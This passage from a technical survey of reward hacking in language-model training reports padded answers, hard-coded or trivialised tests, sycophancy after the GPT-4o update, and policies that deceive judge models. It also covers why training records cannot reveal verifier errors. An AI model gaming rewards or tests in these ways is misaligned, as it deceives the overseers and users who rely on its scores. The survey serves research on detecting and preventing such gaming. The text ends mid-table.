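The unmatched share is 0 when all of the gain is real, 1 when none of it is, and above 1 when quality has fallen. The proxies had one to two billion parameters, and the gold reward was the average of two eight-billion-parameter models. When the proxies picked the best of 64 answers, the unmatched share was 0.42 for those trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 pairs and 0.17 for 80,000 pairs.

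Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy gave better answers to begin with and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The researchers tested only two sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might break down for policies that can.

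### Why the gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed. Among answers whose proxy score is one point higher, the gold score is higher on average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward. The policy improves more slowly than its proxy score rises, but it never gets worse.

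The gold reward can fall only if the relationship between proxy and gold scores changes as the policy moves away from the data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton illustrate this with answer length. If longer answers are always better in the preference data, the proxy may learn to reward extra length even where it no longer helps. They mention that in other experiments, their optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones. The WebGPT policy's overlong answers fit this explanation.

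### How much optimization the data can support

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for the effect of data. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, the largest divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows. Under their law, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

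They derive it from a simplified model in which every possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant. The policy chooses among the relevant answers, and its only information about their quality comes from the comparisons. They prove that its average gain Δ over a policy that knows nothing about the rewards satisfies

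$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, one of which uses only the KL budget K. A standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the minimum of this expression is σ√(2K). Best-of-n sampling gives an intuition for this bound. The best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 log n) above the average, and picking it uses roughly log n nats of KL.

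The other bound depends only on the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the remaining answers, so on average those are no better than a random choice. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact quality of every answer in them, the policy could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM. That answer's quality is roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average.

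The researchers also show that a policy can get close to this limit. If the dataset compares every pair among √(2M) answers, the comparisons determine their complete ranking, and the policy can pick the best one that suits the prompt. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large. The same rate holds when the labels are noisy, as under the Bradley–Terry model, but the constants are worse.

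The law implies that a developer should let the KL budget K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one adds drift without further gains. If p is 1, 1,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6.9 nats. Doubling the budget to 13.8 nats takes a million comparisons, because log(M²) is 2 log M. This thousandfold increase in data raises the achievable gain by a factor of √2, or 41%. If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, the safe length of an RL run also increases by only 41%.

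However, when K exceeds log(pM), the limit levels off, whereas the gold reward in real runs often falls. The law thus helps show where further optimization stops being useful, but not how much damage it does after that.

### Testing the law

To test the law, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias had their 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 user prompts. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, used each proxy to pick the best of N answers for many values of N, and recorded its highest average gold gain. They fitted four formulas to these peaks. The fits for the smallest proxy, which has 0.6 billion parameters, are below. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

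| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

This is strong evidence that the returns from more data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root of log M, since log M itself fits the small proxy almost as well. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than its square root (0.954 against 0.951). With noiseless labels and proxies of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the square root fitted significantly better. Log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over the range tested, where the two curves have nearly the same shape.

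The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so some of the benefit may come from a greater variety of prompts. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less. About a third of the training prompts were about coding and only 7% were about creative writing, so the results don't show whether the law holds equally well for tasks without checkable answers.

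More importantly, the researchers didn't train a policy. They used best-of-N sampling and policy tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled answers to approximate the exact solution of the RLHF objective. Both methods only choose among answers the reference policy has already written, but a policy in training can keep lengthening its answers until they exceed any in that pool. The law has not yet been confirmed in that setting, where length inflation does the most damage.

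### When reward hacking begins

A researcher has to decide when reward hacking begins before claiming that a method delays it. Studies use different criteria, which can put the onset at different points in the same run. Suppose a policy learns to write condolence messages, and a careful reader judges what share of them contain padding.

| Step | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Mean length (tokens) | Padded messages |
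|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 5% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 80 | 10% |
| 300 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 110 | 25% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 150 | 55% |
| 500 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 420 | 95% |
| 600 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 480 | 100% |

In this invented run, the gold reward peaks at step 300, and by step 400 more than half of the messages contain padding. Someone who saw only the preference model's reward and the message length would probably think reward hacking began around step 500, when both jump.

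### The peak of the gold reward

The peak is the criterion closest to what developers care about, and it still occurs in recent systems. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a small judge model that rewarded each answer by checking it against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different developer graded answers to separate test questions. On the medical test, the stronger judge's average score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's average score peaked at about 67% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

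The timing and height of the peak don't show how far the score will fall afterward. When Yang and colleagues ignored a random half of the criteria at each training step, the gold score on the science test still peaked near step 200, at about the same height, but then fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5.

In some runs the gold reward never clearly falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a policy can exploit the proxy from the start of training, or raise its score while quality stays the same. Wang, Du and colleagues observed such a plateau when they trained policies with a KL penalty. In one run, the gold reward levelled off around step 370 of 600 while the proxy reward kept rising. The share of the proxy reward's gain that the gold reward did not match grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end.

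The gold reward can also stay flat while answers change in ways users would notice. In one group of runs, answers grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Policies trained against one of the two proxies stopped answering many simple factual questions and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. The share left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for one policy and from 21% to 98% for another. But across all the runs, the gold reward on ordinary prompts never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

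In some of the best-of-n sampling experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the gold reward fell from the first increase in n. In others it stayed flat or fell and then recovered at large n, so an experimenter who stopped early would have mistaken a temporary dip for the end of useful optimization.

### A jump in reward and length

Developers without a gold model often look for sudden changes in the training curves. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model for emotional conversation and dated the onset of reward hacking to the point where the reward rose rapidly and answers suddenly became much longer. This happened after about 3,000 samples in one run and 4,000 in another.

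This criterion is easy to check and works well for the most blatant length inflation. However, it can't distinguish padding from useful detail, and it may miss answers that grow by a few tokens at each step. It also misses hacking that doesn't involve length, such as flattery. Delaying the jump doesn't necessarily delay the loss of quality, because the jump may come well after the gold reward has peaked, as in the invented run.

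### Counting the answers that use a shortcut

Researchers can date the onset of reward hacking more precisely if they know which shortcut to look for. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to a judge model, such as a bonus for answers that contain self-praise. They placed the onset at the first step where a set percentage of the high-scoring answers used the shortcut and the biased score exceeded the unbiased one by a set amount. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common onset, along with the earliest and latest.

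Hacking appeared in six settings, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, and did not appear in two others. The choice of thresholds made little difference to the onset for most biases, but for one that rewarded a particular format, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds.

Policies learned a shortcut sooner if it tended to occur in good answers early in training. On one dataset, reward hacking began at step 116 for a shortcut that was slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and at step 478 for one that was clearly less common in successful answers. Longer answers are often somewhat better at first, so if this pattern holds, a policy should learn to exploit length early.

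Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, use a simpler criterion, defining the onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers (rollouts) are hacks. They trained models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the model could write its own test function and pass by making the test trivial. In another, it could hard-code the outputs for the examples in the prompt instead of solving the problem. A program could detect both kinds of cheating by running the code against a full set of hidden tests.

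No such detector exists for a condolence message. A developer could use a judge model to check each message for padding, but the judge may share the reward model's bias toward long answers. Padding is also a matter of degree, so the date would depend on how much padding the judge counts as a hack. Even with a perfect detector, a threshold of one half would miss all earlier hacking, including a long period in which 40% of answers are hacks.

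### Predicting the onset

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict when hacking will start before a run begins. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it, or does neither. At each simulated step, SimHack draws outcomes for the problems due then and updates the probabilities. A rewarded hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others, and the researchers estimate the strength of these effects from a few real runs.

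They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict the onset for a model with 4 billion under eight different training recipes. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. When they instead predicted the median of five real runs from five other runs of the same recipe, the average error was 23.5%. The onset therefore varies a lot by chance, so if a new reward delays it by 20% or 30% in a single pair of runs, the difference could easily be luck.

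When hacking starts also depends on training choices other than the reward. Sampling more answers per problem tended to make it start earlier, probably because the model was more likely to come across a rare hack. Four problem orders that the researchers chose with the simulator's help delayed the onset by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. A comparison of two rewards is therefore fair only if the rest of the training recipe stays the same.

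If a run ends before half of the answers are hacks, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset. Suppose one method reaches the threshold at step 100 and another has not reached it when training stops at step 200. The recorded delay is 100 steps, but the true delay is longer, and the second method might never reach the threshold.

### Steps, samples and KL divergence

Studies also measure the onset in different units. SimHack and the experiments with judge models use training steps, *Echo-N1* uses samples, and the formulas of Gao, Schulman and Hilton use KL divergence. Converting samples into steps depends on the batch size and on whether a sample means a prompt or an answer. Wang, Du and colleagues trained on 64 prompts per step with 8 answers to each. At that batch size, 3,000 samples would be about 47 steps if they were prompts and about 6 if they were answers.

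A training change can delay the onset of reward hacking when measured in steps or samples, but not when measured in KL divergence. For example, halving the learning rate usually makes a policy change more slowly, so the onset comes after more steps and samples. If the gold reward still peaks at the same KL divergence, the policy has gone through the same changes more slowly, and its best answers are no better than before. A higher peak in the gold reward is better evidence of improvement than a later onset.

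## Why tasks without a checkable answer are more exposed

Researchers need a gold reward to show that a training method raises that reward's peak. An answer key can serve as the gold reward for mathematics problems, but condolence messages have no equivalent. This makes reward hacking worse in three ways. First, padding can raise a learned score, but it cannot make a wrong answer match an answer key. Second, developers have no independent measure for detecting when quality starts to fall. Third, if they ask other models or a group of users for a second opinion, those evaluators may share the reward model's biases.

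### What a wrong answer can earn

Suppose a policy writes four answers to the question about prime numbers below 20. All four give 75 instead of 77, and one adds a page of explanation. Checked against the answer key, each gets a reward of 0, so their GRPO advantages are zero and training does not reinforce the padding. A reward model that favours thorough explanations might instead score the padded answer 0.6 and the other three 0.2. The padded answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and training makes answers like it more likely.

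Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, compared the two kinds of reward on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A four-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each question and then judged them itself without the answer key, which Zhou used only to measure the results. Zhou then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou told the model to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to accept.

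After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, about the same as before. In a control experiment, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key and kept everything else the same. Accuracy then rose by three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy hardly changed. This is good evidence that the judge's verdicts, rather than the training algorithm, caused the gap to widen in the first experiment.

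The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so length did not cause it to accept them. They had a tidy layout and faulty arithmetic. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the pass rate rose without a gain in accuracy in three of five runs, and in those three the answers also got longer. A judge without an answer key therefore allows several kinds of hacking, including length inflation.

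The possible damage has a limit. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - a\,m \;\le\; 1-a$$

With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can't exceed 0.80, and Zhou measured 0.735. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy started between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap was only about 0.1. A policy that rarely makes mistakes has few wrong answers that could be scored as right. A developer working on condolence messages can't rely on this limit, because nobody can say what share of the messages is correct.

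### Checkable rewards leave gaps too

An answer key protects only the part of a response that it checks. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers trained models to decide whether posts and accounts violate a policy. The model first explained its reasoning and then gave a verdict, and the reward depended only on whether the verdict matched the correct label. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until some were little more than "true" or "false". Factual errors seemed to become rarer, but largely because shorter explanations made fewer claims.

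The developers wanted the model to reason its way through the policy, so a short explanation was not enough even when the verdict was right. With this reward alone, the model's performance also soon stopped improving. They added rewards for the quality and length of the reasoning, which again required a judge model.

The programming models that hard-coded the expected outputs are another example, so a checkable reward is no guarantee against hacking. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when an imperfect checker makes a policy worse. Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q), and over a short stretch of training it changes by

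$$(1-q)\,\Delta p - p\,\Delta q$$

The reward rises while correctness falls whenever the checker accepts more answers but the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows enough to outweigh the gain. For example, if the checker accepts 60% of answers instead of 50%, but the share of those that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, correct answers fall from 45% to 42% of the total.

### Why the training record gives no warning

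Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect the problem from even a complete record of such a run. They compare two cases with the same checker, starting model and training procedure. Every accepted answer is correct in one case, but some are wrong in the other. Since the checker gives the same verdicts in both, the records have the same probability distribution, even if they include every answer, reward and model weight. A monitor that uses only the record would therefore raise an alarm equally often in both cases.

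No correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. If the correct answers and the errors swapped roles, the record would look the same, and the correction would suppress the wrong group. Moya and colleagues show that audits can solve this problem by revealing whether particular accepted answers are correct. A correction based on enough audits can reduce errors while making correct answers more common.

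The proof concerns pass-or-fail rewards, but the argument carries over to learned scores, since a record of high scores looks the same whether or not the answers deserve them. The proof is also a worst-case result, because it assumes the monitor knows nothing else about what makes an answer good. Someone who noticed that every condolence message now ended with a poem would suspect a problem at once. But reading the messages is itself an audit that depends on the reader's opinion.

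### Rubrics and the graders that apply them

Developers often try to make such judgements more objective with rubrics, which are lists of criteria like those Yang and colleagues used in their medical and scientific runs. A rubric for a medical question might include "says when to see a doctor" and "names two common side effects". The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a grader model marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions.

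They used a weak grader in some runs and a strong one in others. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had newly credited and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

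If the grader newly credits criteria worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects the credit for 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. This is a cautious estimate because a credit counts as rejected only when all three models reject it.

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 76–82% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
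| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Growth in answer length, medicine | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Growth in answer length, science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, almost two thirds of the policy's new credit was for criteria it had not met, according to the panel. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise. The weak grader's most common mistake, in about a third of the cases, was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

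The decline was not visible in the training reward. With the weak grader, the reward was highest at or near the end of each run, whereas the panel's score had peaked around the middle. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak grader did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

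The researchers found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The proof by Moya and colleagues doesn't rule out such a signal, because the text of the rubric contains information about quality that the grader's verdicts lack. Because the signal depends on that text, it can't reveal problems that the rubric leaves out.

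### Meeting the criteria without writing a better answer

Such omissions mattered in the medical run with the strong grader. With the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, the same models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02 points.

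Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what rubrics usually reward. In their data, criteria that ask for something to be present carried 90% of the weight, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried less than 9%. The facts a good answer should contain are fairly easy to list, much easier than all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. A policy can therefore gain credit by adding facts, warnings and headings. Over the run, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers did not retrain the policy with different weights, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

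The judges without a rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This probably explains part of the reversal. Most patients would likely agree with these instructions, but the experimenters chose them, and other instructions could have produced a smaller gap.

In this run, the panel's rubric score and the warning sign were both still improving near the end of training, so a developer who relied on them would have kept training. But when the panel judged without the rubric, it rated the trained model's answers worse than the original model's.

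### When a cheap grader is good enough

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about weak graders. The study trained models with up to eight billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using a dozen different graders, and had three leading models score the results. Models trained with a fairly small open grader, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best grader in each setting, at about 1% of the cost of grading with the leading models. An even cheaper grader came within three points on average but lost six points in one medical setting.

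Very poor graders did cause failures. One reduced the smallest policy's answers to about a single token. An eight-billion-parameter model that graded its own answers lost half its score on hard medical questions, even though its verdicts had agreed reasonably well with those of the leading models before training. Agreement on a fixed set of answers is thus an imperfect guide to how well a grader will work in training. In another experiment, a policy exploited even a reward model with 98% accuracy.

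The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On medical questions, Gemma 4 26B agreed with the leading models about as often as the weak grader of Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with their panel, so accuracy alone can't explain the different outcomes. The length of training is a more likely explanation. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their medical policies after about 100 steps and the others after about 50. Mahmoud and colleagues used batches of similar size, and the policy they trained with the weak grader kept improving on HealthBench until step 200. Such a grader may therefore be good enough for a short run but fail in a longer one. The leading models in the study by Plesner and colleagues also used the rubrics, so they could not detect harm that the rubrics don't mention.

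The legal and financial runs also show clear signs of length inflation. Before training, answers averaged about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones. By the end, they averaged about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000, and between 35% and 96% of the answers in each run hit the limit before finishing. Plesner and colleagues did not test for reward hacking and note that they can't tell useful detail from padding in these figures. But an unfinished answer is a defect for any reader, even though it can still earn credit under a rubric for every point made before the cutoff. Because answers grew longer with every grader, cheap or expensive, the rubrics or the training setup, which had no effective KL penalty, are more likely causes than the choice of grader.

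### Judges that accept the same mistakes

Training against one judge can also make wrong answers more convincing to judges from other companies. Zhou tested this with answers from the self-play experiment. After training, the model that had judged its own work accepted 91% of the wrong answers. A Gemma judge, which had played no part in the training, accepted 92%, up from 76% for the wrong answers written before training. A Llama judge accepted 57%, up from 48%, so the policy had not just found a quirk of one model. Even a rule that required judges from three model families to agree let through 55%.

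Zhou then looked for instructions that would make the judge more reliable. When told to recompute the result independently and reject the answer when in doubt, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, even with the policy's answer still in view. Its own answers were correct 97% of the time, so the judge had been able to solve the problems, but the policy's answer had swayed its verdict.

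This remedy works because a judge that commits to an independent answer and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. If it solves 93% of the problems, it can't accept more than about 7% of the wrong answers. The judge therefore has to be good at the task. On programming problems, committing first made a small judge (1.7 billion parameters) slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

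The remedy also works only when answers can be checked for a match. A judge could write its own condolence message before reading the policy's, but two excellent messages might share few words. The judge would then have to decide whether the policy's message was as good as its own, so its preferences would again determine the reward. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work and suggests that judges might commit to a rubric instead.

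A judge can sometimes train a policy well without a reference answer. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a model with 26 billion parameters to estimate the probability that a much smaller policy's answer was correct. Training on this probability raised the policy's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key, and they saw no sign of reward hacking over 100 steps. On problems that the policy usually failed, the judge became overconfident, giving an average probability of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. The method also required some checkable answers, because they first adjusted the judge's probabilities using about 1,000 answers that they knew to be right or wrong. This adjustment wouldn't be possible for a task such as writing condolence messages, which can't be labelled right or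 wrong.

### When the gold judge is fooled as well

The experiments that locate the peak of the gold reward rely on the gold model to identify bad answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where it failed to do so. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge and labelled the data for training smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, and others were generative reward models that reasoned in text first.

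With the direct judges, the reward rose while the gold judge's score fell, as in the work of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. With the reasoning judges, policies also earned very high scores from the gold judge, even on new prompts, so by the usual criterion there was no overoptimization. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing what users had asked. One such policy, with eight billion parameters, won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on the public benchmark Arena-Hard and ranked above several much stronger models. The judge there was GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. Automatic evaluators have also failed to detect hacking in experiments with combined reward models.

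### More data without better taste

In the experiments with a gold model, larger reward models and more preference data delayed the decline of the gold reward, but a single model had labelled all the data. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the preferences of many different people. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, labelled by users' votes, and tested them on three kinds of comparison.

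The reward models steadily improved at spotting answers that contained planted errors or missed the question. On tests with a right answer, such as mathematics and programming, the larger models improved with more data, while the smaller ones gained little or nothing on many of the tests. On subjective tests, which recorded the preferences of people or an AI judge, neither more data nor more parameters produced a clear improvement.

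The researchers attribute this partly to style. As their reward models grew larger, the scores they gave depended less on features such as length, while some of the subjective tests favoured longer or richer answers. A reward model could then get better at judging content and still lose points on the test. Votes on a largely technical forum may also be a poor measure of what people want from a conversation. Either way, a developer can't rely on these tests to show that a reward model is no longer biased towards length, since the tests may have the same bias.

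Scale still helped in other ways. Reward models that started from Wang, Lin and colleagues' large model and then trained on a smaller set of human preferences did better on many tests than those that started from an ordinary language model. Even with the large forum dataset, researchers still had to choose whose preferences to follow.

### The GPT-4o update

People can also like the same qualities in an answer that a reward favors, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In the same account, OpenAI says that the changes together weakened the influence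 of its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's standard evaluations did not detect the problem before the model's release. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company went ahead after good results in trials with a small number of users. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it looks at in such trials, so the trials relied in part on the same kind of feedback as the new reward. A flattering answer could do well in both, which made the trials a poor way to find out whether the reward had encouraged flattery.

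The case doesn't isolate the effect of the new reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that other changes, including the use of memory and fresher data, may have contributed in combination. The case also involved flattery rather than longer answers. OpenAI said it would respond by giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should be harder to increase through flattery but takes longer to measure.

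## Scoring each answer against a reference answer

When a task has no checkable answer, a developer can still have the policy's answer compared with a reference answer. If the task is to write to a grieving friend, the reference might be a decent three-sentence message that someone wrote in advance. The policy then earns its reward by writing a better message than the reference, instead of by raising a score that has no fixed zero. This method, called reference anchoring, suits such tasks because obtaining one good answer is much easier than writing a rule that identifies all of them. However, a reward model still makes the comparison, and if it tends to give long answers higher scores, it may favour them here too.

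### The Echo-N1 experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea while training Echo-N1, their model for emotional conversation. They first trained two reward models on the same preference data. One was a scalar model fine-tuned from the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM. The other was a 32-billion-parameter generative model that inferred what kind of support the user wanted before choosing between two answers.

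WorldPM picked the preferred answer in 98.00% of held-out pairs, and the generative judge did so in 93.30%. On pairs whose answers came from a different language model, WorldPM scored 78.29% and the generative judge 69.00%. The generative judge's test was slightly harder, because a pair counted only if the judge chose correctly with the answers in both orders. Order doesn't affect a scalar model like WorldPM, which scores each answer separately. Even so, a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked WorldPM.

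WorldPM failed as a training reward. When Zhang and colleagues used it with GRPO and with DAPO, answers grew within a few steps until they hit the length limit. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, skips prompts on which all the sampled answers succeed or all fail. The researchers blame the preference data. They had kept only high-scoring answers as the preferred ones, and these were usually longer than the rejected ones. When they checked by hand, the longer answers often were better. But a reward model that had learned only to prefer length would also do well on held-out pairs from the same data, so an accuracy of 98% did not reveal the problem.

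With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily. But that run also differed because its judge compared each answer with a reference and a second reward model rewarded answers for sounding human. Very long replies to a friend's message may sound less human, so the second reward alone could have limited their length.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the reference separately, with WorldPM as the reward model throughout. One run used WorldPM's raw score as the reward. Another used WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's answer would beat a high-scoring answer from the preference data. Reward and length rose sharply after about 3,000 samples with the raw score and about 4,000 with the reference. Basing the reward only on whether the answer won or lost, instead of on its probability of winning, also delayed the rise. The researchers suggest that people judge which of two answers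 is better but rarely how much better, so a win-or-lose reward fits the data more closely and is harder to exploit.

The evidence for a delay is fairly weak. The researchers read the onsets from the training curves and had no gold reward to track answer quality, so an answer written after 3,500 samples may have been no better with the reference than without it. They also report no repeated runs or random seeds for the comparison. Since the onset varied widely between repeated runs in the SimHack experiments, a delay of one third between two single runs could be partly or wholly due to chance.

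### What the comparison changes

The mathematics gives a clearer idea of what a reference can do. Let r_i be the score of answer i and r_ref the score of the reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that answer i beats the reference is

$$P_i = \sigma(r_i - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The formula subtracts the reference score and then squashes the difference into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function σ. In GRPO, the subtraction alone has no effect. All the answers in a group share a reference, and GRPO responds only to differences between their scores, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also points out:

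$$\frac{(r_i - r_{\text{ref}}) - (\bar{r} - r_{\text{ref}})}{\mathrm{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

A reference can therefore change GRPO training only through the squashing. The reference's score determines which differences between answers remain large after it. Near the reference score, the probability rises by roughly 0.25 per point, but six points above it, the rise is only about 0.0025 per point.

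Suppose four condolence messages score 1, 2, 3 and 8, and the reference scores 2. The last message is full of padding, which the reward model scores highly. The table shows the advantages under three kinds of reward. A tie with the reference counts as a loss.

| Score | Advantage from raw score | Probability of beating the reference | Advantage from probability | Win or lose | Advantage from win or lose |
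|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.93 | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.56 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 3 | −0.19 | 0.73 | +0.39 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 8 | +1.67 | 0.998 | +1.38 | 1 | +1.00 |

The padded message's advantage falls from 1.67 with raw scores to 1.38 with the sigmoid and 1.00 with win-or-lose rewards. The advantage of the shorter message, which scores 3, changes even more. It is better than the reference, but with raw scores the padded message raises the group mean to 3.5, so training makes the shorter message less likely. With the sigmoid, training makes it more likely, and with win-or-lose rewards its advantage equals the padded message's.

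*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes the same problem with raw scores. One wrongly extreme score inflates the group's mean and standard deviation and gives its answer an outsized advantage. GRPO caps this advantage at √(G − 1) for a group of G answers, which is 1.73 for four answers. If the padded message scored 80 instead of 8, its advantage would rise only from 1.67 to 1.73. But the other three would get −0.61, −0.58 and −0.55, so training would hardly distinguish the best of them from the worst. After the sigmoid, the change from 8 to 80 would barely affect any of the four advantages.

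The squashing depends only on scores, so it treats a padded message and an excellent one with the same score alike. If the last message deserved its 8, the policy would learn less from its best work. Anchoring also doesn't stop padding from lifting a message just past the reference. If three sentences of filler raise a score from 1 to 3, the padded message counts as a full win. This may be why the reference in the Echo-N1 experiment delayed the jump in length but didn't prevent it.

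### When every answer wins

Later in training, the four messages might score 6, 7, 8 and 9, still against a reference that scores 2.

| Score | Advantage from raw score | Probability of beating the reference | Advantage from probability | Advantage from win or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
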